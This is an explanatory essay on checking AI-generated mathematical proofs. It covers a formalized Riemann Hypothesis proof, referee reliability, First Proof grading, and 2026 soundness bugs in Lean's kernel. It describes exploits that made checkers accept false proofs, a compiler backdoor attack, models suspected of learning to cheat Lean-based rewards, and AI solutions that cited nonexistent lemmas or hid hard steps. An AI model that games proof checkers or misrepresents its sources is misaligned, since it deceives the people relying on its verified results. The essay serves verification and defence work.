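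The proof quickly became much shorter. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, released a new version that proves the same five theorems. Its compact edition has 112,827 lines, about 76,000 of them code, and is roughly 150 times shorter than the original. A longer edition is meant to be more readable. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through six kernels, and all six accepted it after a five-hour run. A shorter proof is not necessarily one that people understand, and the release carried a notice that "No mathematician has read it through".

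Explanations for human readers have made less progress. With the help of AI models, Rubinstein produced a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. The guide shows how the Riemann Hypothesis follows from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms but proves none of them outright. AI agents have also written a unit-by-unit account of the compact edition, but no human had refereed it when Fukui described it in late November.

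The most recent account, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), is from 2 December and gives a short derivation that builds on Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. Both writers can explain why a bound on primes would imply the Riemann Hypothesis, but neither has given readers a full proof of the bound. The missing proof contains most of what is new and, according to the atlas, is where the difficulty lies.

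On 24 November, Anurag Sahay, Will Sawin and Lior Silberman proposed that mathematicians tackle this as a Polymath project, an open collaboration in which anyone can contribute online. One of its goals is a proof of both hypotheses that people can read. Alpöge expects the argument to become massively simpler, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose reaction Torres summarises, thinks that distilling the ideas will take years. The first two weeks gave some support to both views, since Anthropic's team cut the proof's length greatly in five days, but the hardest part was still unexplained a week later.

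### What persuaded mathematicians

Refereeing mattered much less for the proofs of Perelman, Hales and Mochizuki than its reputation suggests. Perelman's proof was not refereed, but reading was enough to validate it because independent groups managed to rebuild the argument. Hales's referees worked conscientiously but could not finish checking his proof, so they could not give a definite answer. A journal approved Mochizuki's proof, but neither that approval nor years of discussion convinced other experts of a step they did not believe.

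The earlier formal proofs don't show whether machine checking is enough by itself. Until recently people had to write formal proofs by hand, so a team had also studied each machine-checked proof for years. Alpöge's proof was machine-checked, but Claude did much of the mathematics and nobody had worked through the whole argument. The people who wrote about it afterwards mostly set out to explain it. Rubinstein, Holtz and the proposers of the Polymath project could have looked for an error instead, and the obvious reason they did not is that they believed the theorem. A machine check, together with human review of a short statement, was therefore enough to settle whether the theorem was true.

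A defender of community acceptance could fairly object that this evidence comes from very few people. A survey of number theorists would be better evidence than the conduct of those who chose to get involved. A defender could also object that Lean's developers and users have an interest in people trusting Lean. That applies to the joint statement, but much less to Sutherland and Rubinstein, who are number theorists and published results that others could repeat.

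Mathematicians have not yet fully accepted the proof, as Fukui says. Nobody can teach it, and its methods will be hard to use elsewhere until somebody understands them. The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules for the Millennium Prizes still require publication, a two-year wait and "general acceptance". Fukui argues that these rules belong to a time when nobody could check correctness directly. That argument is persuasive for correctness, but a prize committee may reasonably want to know what a proof contributes before rewarding the people behind it, and two years may be about right for that.

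The Riemann Hypothesis was also an unusually favourable case. Experts had agreed on the formal statement before the proof existed, everyone knew the problem was important, and dozens of people were willing to lend their computers. Alpöge was an established number theorist at a leading AI company. Fukui, who works outside the profession, points out that the kernel would have produced the same result for an unknown author, but that we can't tell whether anyone would have run it by the next morning. Most AI-generated proofs have none of these advantages. Many concern problems that few people follow, and some use definitions that the AI system wrote itself, which somebody has to read before a kernel's acceptance of the proof means much.

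## How well human reviewers find errors

Few AI-written proofs will get the attention that the Riemann Hypothesis did. More than half of OpenAI's 722 papers came without any Lean code, so only readers can catch the errors in those. There is no reliable figure for how many errors referees find, but there is good evidence about how they work and a record of errors they missed.

### What referees do with a proof

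*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) is based on interviews with 87 journal editors and eight people who work for publishers, and on about 100 technical referee reports. Editors usually ask only one mathematician to check a paper, because they think it wasteful for two people to repeat so much work. A typical check takes eight to ten hours, although some interviewees had spent 50 hours on one paper.

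Referees rarely read line by line. They look for the structure of the argument and then go to the steps where they expect trouble. One said that an expert might open a 70-page paper on a well-known problem at page 37, knowing that the real difficulty had to be there. Referees often skip what looks plausible. One read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, thought it excellent, and "simply believed the second part". This is a sensible way to spend ten hours, since an expert can often tell that a method is too weak for the result it supposedly proves. But referees who read this way will probably miss an error in a passage that looks routine.

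Referees rarely find an outright mistake. More often they find a gap, meaning a step they cannot follow, and it may be unclear whether the paper or the reader is at fault. One referee reread a proof and could no longer see why they had objected to it. Authors can usually fill a gap by writing more carefully, but occasionally they find they can't.

Refereeing exposed the gap in Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Two referees, one of them Katz, worked on the manuscript for a whole summer and emailed Wiles questions every day. Wiles answered Katz's questions easily until he reached one that he couldn't. Katz had already sat through Wiles's lecture course on the proof without noticing the problem. Even an excellent reader had to read much more slowly to find it, and very few papers get a whole summer of anyone's time.

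The editors told Greiffenhagen that peer review "adds a bit of certainty", and most thought the community would eventually find any mistake in an important paper. Editors are well placed to judge how referees behave, but less able to judge how many errors remain, because they hear only about the errors somebody found.

### Errors that survived study and use

Authors may find more of the mistakes in their papers than anyone else does, often when they try to reuse a result. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees withdrew a paper from *Inventiones Mathematicae*, a leading journal, after reading the printer's proofs and finding a serious mistake that the referee had missed. Someone else proved the theorem two years later.

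Voevodsky's mistakes went unnoticed for longer. In 1999 and 2000 he lectured on a paper he had written several years earlier, while the mathematician Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that a key lemma was wrong. By his account, several groups had studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work since 1993, and none had noticed the error. He replaced the lemma with a weaker one that was enough for the applications.

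Another of Voevodsky's papers, written with Mikhail Kapranov and published in 1991, had a false main theorem. On the *Publications* page of his website, Voevodsky credits Carlos Simpson with showing this and adds that the error "probably lies in the proof of Lemma 3.4", so he was not certain where the proof failed even after learning that the theorem was false. According to Fukui's summary, Voevodsky's explanation is that nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail.

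These cases count against the claim that acceptance is good evidence of correctness. The first paper had been through much of what De Millo and colleagues thought would expose mistakes, including discussion and reuse by other mathematicians. Still, the results that depended on the lemma survived, which fits the editors' view that fatal errors in important work are less common than repairable ones.

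It is hard to say how typical Voevodsky was. In 1935 Maurice Lecat identified 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians, but his list cannot show how many errors remain undiscovered. Fukui cites a 2013 study by Joseph Grcar, who found that published mathematics does not have notably fewer errors than other fields, although mathematicians publish very few corrections. If Grcar is right, corrections are rare mainly because mathematicians leave many published errors uncorrected.

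### Why agreement does not measure reliability

Counting how often two referees agree about the same paper does not measure their reliability, as the mathematician and logician Benedikt Löwe has shown. A referee's recommendation combines a judgment about whether the paper is correct with a judgment about whether it is interesting enough for the journal, and disagreement about interest hides what the referees know about correctness.

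Suppose that 20 percent of submissions have a fatal flaw and every referee spots it. Each referee recommends accepting 45 percent of the other papers, more or less at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, would then be 0.14, on a scale where 0 means two referees agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 means they always agree.

Now suppose that referees spot only 80 percent of fatal flaws, that 29.5 percent of submissions have one, and that referees recommend half of the papers in which they see no flaw. Kappa is again 0.14, so an editor who knew only kappa could not tell referees who spot every fatal flaw from referees who miss a fifth of them.

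Asking referees about correctness alone would remove this difficulty, but two referees who learned the subject from the same teachers may both skip the same false step and agree that the proof is correct.

### A correct forecast and a missing step

A reviewer can also correctly judge that a proof is wrong without finding an error in it. A number theory journal returned Fukui's failed magic-square proof with a short note from a reviewer who had not looked for an error. The reviewer explained that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a subtle mistake, that this one was very unlikely to be an exception, and that few number theorists would agree to search a long paper for the mistake. The reviewer advised Fukui to write the argument in Lean, with the help of AI coding agents, and make it public before submitting it anywhere.

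Fukui had never used Lean but spent several months following the advice. The argument used induction on the number of different primes of a certain kind that divide the entries of the square. Lean accepted the cases with up to two such primes. The gap was in the general step, where the sixty-page manuscript did not account for expressions that can take a square value without being the square of a polynomial, as t² + 1 does at t = 0.

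Fukui had to recognise this gap himself after writing out the missing claim, because Lean did not identify it the way a good referee might have. The reviewer's forecast was right, and it was an efficient use of a few minutes. But the same forecast would have applied to a correct proof by an unknown author, and it did not identify anything for Fukui to repair. The useful part of the note was the test it suggested, which could come out either way.

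### Expert referees and AI-written proofs

The best evidence on how experts cope with AI-written proofs comes from First Proof, which tests AI systems on unpublished research problems. Its first batch, in February 2026, was not formally graded, and according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. It initially thought one of its attempts was probably correct, but reassessed it after criticism from experts and other readers.

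*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test than the first batch. The organizers ran four AI systems themselves on ten problems whose solutions the contributors had found but not published. They recruited 30 expert referees, three for each problem, and brought them together at Harvard for two days. Two or three referees graded each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it.

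Each solution received one of four verdicts. "Minor revisions" meant that any mathematical error was so easy to fix that the referee would not need to see the correction, and "major revisions" meant that the repair would take significant work. The referees' reports led to the following results:

| Verdict | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 5 |
| Minor revisions | 12 |
| Major revisions | 3 |
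| Rejected | 19 |

Only the first two verdicts counted as passes, so 17 solutions passed and 22 failed. The referees caught some errors that would have fooled most readers. One solution to a problem about random equations cited a published theorem as if it held everywhere. The theorem holds only almost everywhere, meaning that it may fail on a set of probability zero, and the misquotation hid the main difficulty of the problem. Another solution quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem.

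These conditions were probably better than most papers will get, and the work was still unpleasant. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Scientific American that grading an AI-generated solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". One solution was on matroids, which are abstract structures that generalise independence, and the referees debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. The solution presented a crucial claim as a known fact, but one of its citations covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a way to prove it.

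The third batch, in October 2026, penalised systems for wasting referees' time in this way. Referees scored each solution from −1 to 1, and submitting nothing scored 0. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that one system, Siege, withheld half of its answers. The five systems passed 9, 7, 4, 3 and 0 of the ten problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling this batch with June's because both the problems and the scoring had changed, so these results may not mean that the best systems had improved.

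First Proof does not show how many errors its referees missed. Its standard for correctness is their verdicts, so a proof with a flaw that every referee overlooked would count as correct.

### Whether polished prose hides mistakes

Referees rely partly on how a proof is written. An editor told Greiffenhagen that when the level of detail suddenly changes and the writing becomes a little careless, "I would want every word to be checked." Klowden and Tao worry that AI systems remove such signs, leaving proofs "odorless."

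The second batch partly supports the worry. Abouzaid and colleagues report that AI solutions tended to treat routine steps in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". One solution to the matroid problem was generally lucid, but in place of its most crucial step it had only a vague paragraph that cited important but irrelevant books and papers. A human author stuck there might have shown it. Referees thought another, correct solution was perhaps slightly better written than a typical human paper, so reviewers can't use good writing to distinguish sound solutions from unsound ones.

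But the lucid solution did not fool the specialists, who knew which step was difficult and saw that the text barely addressed it. The level of detail still changed, but a reader had to know the subject to recognise it. Readers are more likely to be fooled when they are outside their own specialty or too rushed to work out which step should be hard.

False citations may be a more serious problem than smooth prose. A referee with ten hours cannot reread every paper that a proof cites and will normally trust an author who says that a lemma is known. Two AI systems based their solutions to a probability problem on lemmas that did not appear in the sources they cited. Referees constructed a counterexample to one lemma, and a slight weakening of the other would have implied an unproved conjecture. Referees also consider an author's record in a particular field, but this helps little when an AI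 system writes confidently about every field.

First Proof did not compare the same error in polished and clumsy prose, so it doesn't show how much the polish matters. Some AI writing also made checking harder without hiding anything. Referees complained of undefined terms, missing diagrams and arguments so pedantic that the referees lost track of the reasoning.

### The review of OpenAI's ten results

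On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with its own chapter in a long manuscript. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) surveys 18 assessments of these chapters and finds no surviving confirmed error in any main result. The Sienickis wrote some of the assessments themselves, so their survey is not independent of the reviews it covers.

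Reviewers often checked only part of an argument, so the 18 assessments are not equivalent to 18 full checks. Three of the chapters received only one assessment each. For Chapter 1, one reviewer independently recalculated a central constant, ½ log₂(2π/e), or about 0.604, and got the same value, but did not rederive all the estimates behind the proof. The match is reassuring because many kinds of mistake would have changed the constant, but it leaves much of the chapter unchecked.

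Reviewers disagreed most about Chapter 8. Neither of its two assessments identified an error, but one recommended minor revisions and the other major ones, because several steps in the analysis were too compressed to verify. Sienicki and Sienicki classify this as incomplete verification, which is fair and more informative than averaging the two recommendations.

An early audit wrongly objected to a lemma in Chapter 6, which is about games that players repeat many times in parallel. The lemma involves the average probability of *failure* in the remaining rounds, which the manuscript writes with a bar over the symbol for success. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the formula now referred to the probability of success. The audit objected that the lemma had this backwards, and one could even have constructed a counterexample to the altered formula. The Sienickis,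 who wrote the revised audit, withdrew the objection after someone checked the typeset page.

Reviewers can raise false alarms as well as miss errors, and the reasoning behind a false alarm may be perfectly sound. Anyone who uses similar software to give papers to an AI reviewer runs the same risk.

Later research supported some results without anyone having to read the original proofs closely. Chapter 7 showed that it is hard even to approximate the closest point to a target in a high-dimensional grid to within a factor of *n*^(1/400). Another researcher then proved the same for a larger factor, close to *n*^(1/8). If that proof is valid and uses the same definitions, Chapter 7's result follows from it. For Chapter 4, a separate counterexample confirmed that a conjecture of Alain Connes is false, but it did not establish OpenAI's stronger claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

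The reviewers found no errors, but this is weak evidence of how well they can find them. OpenAI's model had also formalized the main results in Lean, so there were probably few serious errors to find, and even careless reviewers could have found none.

### Known errors in programs

Reviewers are easier to measure on programs, because an experimenter can give them code with known errors and count how many they find. In *A Controlled Experiment in Program Testing and Code Walkthroughs/Inspections* (1978), Glenford Myers asked 59 experienced professionals to look for errors in a small program that contained 15. They found about five on average, but results varied widely. Reading the code in a group worked about as well as running tests. The most effective method was to have two people work separately and pool their findings.

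In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1987) found that professional programmers detected more faults by reading code than by testing it. Reading was best at revealing faults in how parts of a program fit together, while testing against the specification was best at revealing faults in the order and conditions under which the program ran its steps. These experiments are old and used small programs, but they are evidence against assuming that a competent reader will see most of what is wrong.

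Studies of AI-written code have mostly recorded what reviewers decide. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025) examined 567 changes that developers wrote with the help of Claude Code and proposed to open-source projects. Maintainers accepted about 84 percent of them, more than half of those without further modification. This could mean that the changes were good or that maintainers were lenient.

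METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in 2025 called *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of them. The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. Models have improved so much since then that the slowdown is a poor guide to the present, but the trial shows that checking and correcting AI output can use up the time that generating it saves.

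METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) asked maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests, and they would have rejected roughly half. Reviewers therefore catch problems that tests miss. But the maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written fixes they were shown, all of which the projects had adopted, so some of their rejections reflect differences in taste or strictness. None of these studies counted the defects that reviewers missed in AI-written code, though that number would matter most to someone relying on the code.

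### What a second reader adds

Suppose a reader finds 60 percent of the errors in a proof, a hypothetical rate that is higher than the one in Myers's experiment. That leaves 40 percent. If a second reader works independently and finds 60 percent of the errors the first one missed, 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16 percent, remain. A third such reader would leave 6.4 percent.

Real readers are not independent in this sense. Suppose every reader misses the same fifth of the errors, such as a false lemma that everyone in the field believes, and independently finds 75 percent of the rest. Each reader still finds 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 percent of all errors, but two readers together now miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25² = 25 percent, and adding readers cannot bring this below 20 percent. Voevodsky's lemma, which several seminars had studied, suggests that such errors exist.

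The reliability of a favourable report also depends on how many of the submitted proofs are flawed. In First Proof's second batch, 56 percent of solutions failed. At that rate, 100 proofs would include 56 flawed ones and 44 sound ones. The table shows what happens if each flawed proof has one serious error, readers never raise a false alarm, and a proof passes only when no reader finds an error.

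| Readers | Flawed proofs that pass | Share of passing proofs that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 22 | 34% |
| Two, independent | 9 | 17% |
| Two, with shared blind spots | 14 | 24% |

If only 10 of the 100 proofs had been flawed, a single reader would have accepted 94 proofs, of which 4, or about 4 percent, were flawed. Refereeing may therefore have seemed more reliable than it was because most mathematicians submit careful work. The same ten hours of reading gives much less assurance about a proof from a source that is often wrong.

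The calculation also suggests that a second check is most valuable when it fails for different reasons than the first. If the first check is a human referee, a proof assistant's kernel meets this condition better than another referee does.

### AI reviewers

Having an AI model read a proof costs far less than having a specialist read it. Adding a model to human review would help even if it were no better than people at finding errors, as long as it missed different ones. Evidence on whether it does is scarce, and some of it suggests that AI reviewers can share a bias with one another.

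*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The system used AI verifiers to choose which proofs to submit, and a separate jury of models graded its best ones. The verifiers and the jury each gave the final set about 32 points out of 42, while the official human graders gave it 30. That is close for problems at this level, but both AI scores were too high by about the same amount, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. The totals do not show whether the verifiers and the jury misjudged the same proofs.

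Adding more AI reviewers can also create a false impression of agreement. In a run that *Viva La Vida* (2026) examines, a model wrongly claimed to have solved a problem, and all three AI verifiers appeared to reject its proof. Two had found real flaws. The third never assessed the proof because its connection failed, and the software recorded that failure as a rejection. The verdict was right, and rejecting by default is safer than accepting by default, but anyone reading the stored result would have counted three judgments instead of two.

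AI reviewers are also weak at checking citations, at least in First Proof's second batch. Abouzaid and colleagues report many citation failures, even though the academic teams' systems tried to check their references. Richard Schwartz had posed a problem about Möbius bands, and several solutions closely followed a recent paper of his without properly crediting it. One reused his terminology and even his labels. The human referees recognised the source immediately.

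Comparing AI and human reviewers directly requires proofs with known errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) builds a test from the second batch's referee reports. It leaves out one error-prone system and keeps only solutions on which the referees agreed, leaving 13 flawed proofs and 3 correct ones. This is a reasonable test of whether an AI checker can find the errors that these referees found. But three correct proofs are too few to measure false alarms well, and the test cannot show whether AI catches errors that people miss, because an error that every referee overlooked is not in the answer key.

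Formal proofs could provide a better answer key for testing reviewers. A researcher could take a theorem whose proof a proof assistant's kernel has accepted, write the proof in ordinary prose, insert errors at known places, and have people and AI systems review it separately. Counting the errors that both missed would show how often they fail to notice the same ones.

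## Whether the checking software can be trusted

Using formal proofs as an answer key assumes that the kernel accepted them correctly. But people write kernels, so kernels can contain mistakes. DeMillo and Lipton object that a mathematician who checks a proof with a program needs some way of checking the program, and then some way of checking that, with no obvious place to stop.

### The regress objection

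Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, is the best-known statement of this worry. Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it translates a login program. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code, the text that programmers write, can see the alteration, so the attacker adds a second one that makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translates a new version of itself. The attacker can then delete both from the source code. The source code now contains no trace of the attack, but every login program that the compiler produces still accepts the secret password.

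The same thing could happen to a proof assistant. Someone might read every line of its kernel, find no fault, and still run a copy that a corrupt compiler had built to accept false proofs. An accidental bug in the compiler, the operating system or the processor could have the same effect.

A faulty checker can also do far more damage than a mistake in one paper, because anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a checker has accepted both a statement P and its negation. P implies "P or Q", whatever Q is. Since the negation of P rules out P, Q must be true. Q could be the Riemann Hypothesis or its negation. DeMillo and Lipton call this danger to shared libraries a "Single Point of Collapse".

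Journals have published false theorems for centuries, but mathematicians do not use the resulting contradictions to prove whatever they like. An AI system that searches for anything the checker will accept might do that. A person who writes honest proofs would find a kernel bug only by accident, so such bugs are a more serious problem for AI-generated proofs than they were for the hand-written ones of earlier decades.

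### What a Lean check relies on

A Lean check relies first on Lean's logic, which includes basic rules and three standard axioms. One axiom treats two propositions as equal if each implies the other. Another lets a definition merge objects that count as the same, such as ½ and 2/4. The third, the axiom of choice, lets a proof pick an object from any nonempty collection.

*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier work showing that Lean's logic is free of contradiction exactly if a certain extension of ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is. The extension adds infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations. Bresolin and Mamino prove that Lean's logic and the extended set theory can prove exactly the same statements among those that concern only whole numbers and sets of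 whole numbers, such as Fermat's Last Theorem. Referees generally take ZFC for granted, so the large cardinals are the only extra assumption. Set theorists have studied them for about a century without finding a contradiction.

The check also relies on the kernel, and therefore on the C++ compiler that built it. Most proofs do not depend on Lean's own compiler, because the kernel does their calculations by following the rules of the logic. This can be slow, so Lean also lets a proof use the result of compiled code without the kernel checking it, and records the assumption that the result is correct as an extra axiom.

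In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security firm Trail of Bits "proved" the theorem in a few lines by exploiting a contradiction in Lean. For certain extreme inputs, the compiled version of one of Lean's low-level text functions gave different answers from the function's logical definition. Lean's editor showed blue check marks beside the result. But the command that lists a theorem's axioms returned four instead of three, and the fourth showed that the proof had relied on the compiler.

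Jason Rute, who works on AI for theorem proving, warned on the Lean users' forum that, as a rule of thumb, every axiom "makes the proof twice as hard to trust" (Rute, 2025). Rute could still imagine a good proof that assumes one important earlier result because it is too hard to formalize. However, the list of axioms cannot reveal a bug in the kernel, because a proof needs no extra axiom if the kernel wrongly accepts one of its steps.

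Finally, a check relies on hardware. A faulty memory chip could turn a rejection into an acceptance, but the same error is very unlikely to happen on several machines, and dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof independently.

### The bugs of 2026

Breitner, who works on Lean, writes that for many years people found very few serious bugs in its kernel. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding them, and discoveries briefly spiked in Lean, its other checkers and other proof assistants.

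Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean in July with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, explains in *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) that a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. But the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already have cheated in cruder ways.

The Collatz case was more serious. The Collatz conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly apply one rule, which is to halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", written with AI assistance, and the kernel accepted it.

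De Moura traces the failure to the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by the ways to build its members, and a nested one refers to itself inside another type, such as a tree defined as a list of smaller trees. The kernel rewrites these definitions into a simpler form before checking them, and in some cases the rewriting removed part of the definition before the kernel had inspected it. The part of Lean that processes ordinary input does inspect that part, so only a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel could exploit the bug. De Moura calls this a bug in the implementation because Lean's logic does not allow the definitions that exploit it.

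Kiran Gopinathan found the bug on 28 July. The developers had a fix an hour after he reported the bug and released the fix the same day. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped them search the kernel with an AI system that specialises in cybersecurity, and they found several more programming mistakes.

| Fault | How people found it | Repair | What would still have exposed a false proof |
|---|---|---|---|
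| Kernel bug that needed a program in the same process | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Released 22 July | Checking an exported copy of the proof |
| Kernel's handling of nested types | Kumar's "disproof", which Gopinathan traced to the bug | Fix within an hour of the report | An up-to-date version of nanoda, an independent checker |
| Other mistakes in the kernel | Selsam, with OpenAI's cybersecurity system | All fixed by 1 August | nanoda |
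| Compiled text function outside the kernel | Trail of Bits, with GPT-5.6 | Memory fault in about three hours, the rest in five days | The list of axioms |

The fault in the text function affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. De Moura does not say how long the Collatz bug had existed. If it had survived for years, that would show that earlier scrutiny had achieved little. Neither he nor Breitner reports that any accepted theorem was invalidated. The newer checker con-leche, which does not share the kernel's code, has since checked all of Mathlib. A Mathlib theorem that depended on one of these bugs would probably have failed that check.

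DeMillo and Lipton quote Lean's home page as saying that its kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". The bugs show that this claim was too strong. The quick repairs are reassuring, but they began only after someone reported a problem. In the Collatz case the report took three days, even though people were bound to examine such a sensational result. A false lemma in an obscure field could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

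### What happened in the Collatz case

DeMillo and Lipton correctly say that the kernel accepted the false disproof and that the independent checker nanoda also missed the error. But they blame nanoda's failure on "shared architectural blind spots", which the developers' account contradicts. According to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), nanoda did not have the kernel's bug. It had an unrelated one, which Jeremy Chen had reported and a newer version had already corrected. Only a week-old copy of nanoda accepted the disproof. Paulson, whom DeMillo and Lipton cite, wrote only that nanoda had "somehow" missed the error.

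The episode, which they also present as AI-generated falsehoods corrupting the checkers, was closer to a demonstration. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post by two formal-methods practitioners who give their names as Max and Thomas, explains that Kumar used the bug "cheekily" to help launch his company. The company uses Candle, a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light that Kumar co-wrote. Anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat.

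DeMillo and Lipton's suspicion about shared faults still has some merit. VulnCheck's vulnerability record, *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), lists two missing checks in the official kernel. One is the gap in nested types, and the other appears to be the same kind of omission that de Moura describes in nanoda. If the record is right, two programmers working in different languages overlooked the same detail, although nanoda did check the part of the definition that the kernel skipped.

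### Whether AI systems exploit bugs unasked

Kumar's disproof does not show that an AI system will cheat when asked for an honest proof. Breitner wrote in December that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. He had seen only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky. A year earlier, Rute had said that AI systems rarely exploited Lean's quirks to make a bad proof look good, though he was including much simpler tricks, such as placing inconsistent assumptions before a theorem.

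This is encouraging, but Breitner would not have learned of an exploit that worked perfectly. Max also points out that companies reward models in training for proofs that Lean accepts, and that such training has repeatedly produced models that cheat. He suspects some of the bugs OpenAI reported may have been found that way, but says this is unclear.

Max and Thomas have bet $256 on the question. The bet concerns comparator, a tool that checks a Lean proof against a trusted statement. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result passes comparator and is found to be flawed only after at least two experienced Lean programmers have discussed the proof and at least 48 hours have passed. The flaw could be a bug or a subtle misstatement. Thomas, who reviews Lean code for the Mathlib Initiative, expects more bugs and expects some models to cheat, but he is betting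 that the community would catch these problems sooner because suspicious code needs distinctive commands and people can inspect a proof in many ways.

In a comment reproduced by Openwall (2026), a site for security notices, de Moura also warned of such exploits: "This is going to keep happening." It seems sensible to plan for AI systems that look for bugs, whether or not any have done so without being asked.

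### Inert copies and independent checkers

Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean processes them, and these can change how Lean reads the rest of the file. To avoid this danger, people export the finished proof to a data file and check that instead. The file lists definitions, statements and proof terms but contains no code to run. Exporting would have stopped Hulin's bug but not the Collatz bug, because the Collatz bug's bad definition was part of the exported data. The Lean Language Reference makes the same distinction for the summer's other fixes and recommends external checkers for bugs that survive export.

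The official kernel is written in C++, nanoda in Rust, and other checkers in Lean itself. The Lean Kernel Arena now has 36 checkers, but not all of them are independent. Its page *Checker "lean4lean"* describes that checker as "not really an independent implementation", because its programmers derived it from the C++ kernel. It also had the Collatz bug. Another checker, sonanoda, is a modified copy of nanoda. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, sonanoda rejects all 49 bad proofs in the Arena's soundness tests, but these can only test for kinds of mistake that somebody has already thought of.

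Paulson doubts that a second checker is worth the trouble. When he wrote in late July, he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura's post-mortem reported that a second checker, nanoda, had caught every mistake that Selsam's search had found in the official kernel. People had gone looking for these mistakes, so the results do not show that nanoda has ever stopped a false theorem that somebody believed, but they do show that the two programs have different bugs.

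A second checker helps more against accidental errors than against deliberate cheating. If an honest author's proof accidentally triggers a rare bug in one checker, it will hardly ever trigger an unrelated bug in another. Someone who is trying to cheat can look for a bug in each checker and combine them, as Kumar's proof did. Each extra checker adds to the cheater's work, but success still doesn't depend on luck. The same AI model may also find both bugs. Kumar thought it was a coincidence that the nanoda bug was reported just before his proof, but he could not rule out that his model had seen the report. Breitner suggested that models had become strong enough to find such bugs at about the same time.

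Paulson would prefer a smaller kernel than Lean's, which has inductive types and their bookkeeping built in. Isabelle and HOL Light construct these types from a few simple principles. This is tedious for the programmers but keeps the complicated code outside the kernel, where a mistake can make a proof fail but cannot make a false one pass. His argument about design is good, and Lean's developers are now simplifying their kernel. Paulson also says that Isabelle has had soundness bugs, so a small kernel reduces the risk without removing it.

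### Checkers that come with a proof

A more ambitious reply is to prove that a checker cannot accept a falsehood. Breitner first tried a slightly different approach, asking Claude on 30 July to modify nanoda so that it justified each step in set theory as it ran. The result could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical. He and Claude then produced con-leche, which needs only one proof to cover every file it will ever check.

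The proof interprets Lean's logic in set theory. Each type corresponds to a set, and each object of that type to a member of the set. Since a proposition is also a type, a proof of it corresponds to a member of its set. The proposition "False" corresponds to the empty set, which has no members. De Moura reports that everything con-leche accepts has such an interpretation, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of "False".

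This theorem depends on two assumptions. The first is that the set theory behind the interpretation is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The second is that the official Lean kernel, which checked the theorem, correctly accepted it.

The second assumption is somewhat circular, because the proof about con-leche could in principle depend on an undiscovered bug in the official kernel. But people would then need to worry about one proof instead of every proof that con-leche checks, and they can scrutinise that one much more closely, including with other kernels. They must also read the theorem to make sure it describes the right program and the right kind of consistency.

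The theorem covers con-leche's algorithm, but not the compiler that turns it into a working program or the supporting code that program uses. Thompson's argument applies to those parts. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Anyone who runs both checkers depends on two different compilers. A bug in one compiler would go undetected only if the other had a matching bug, and an attacker would have to corrupt both. Because the checkers share an algorithm, running both would not protect against a mistake in the theorem about it.

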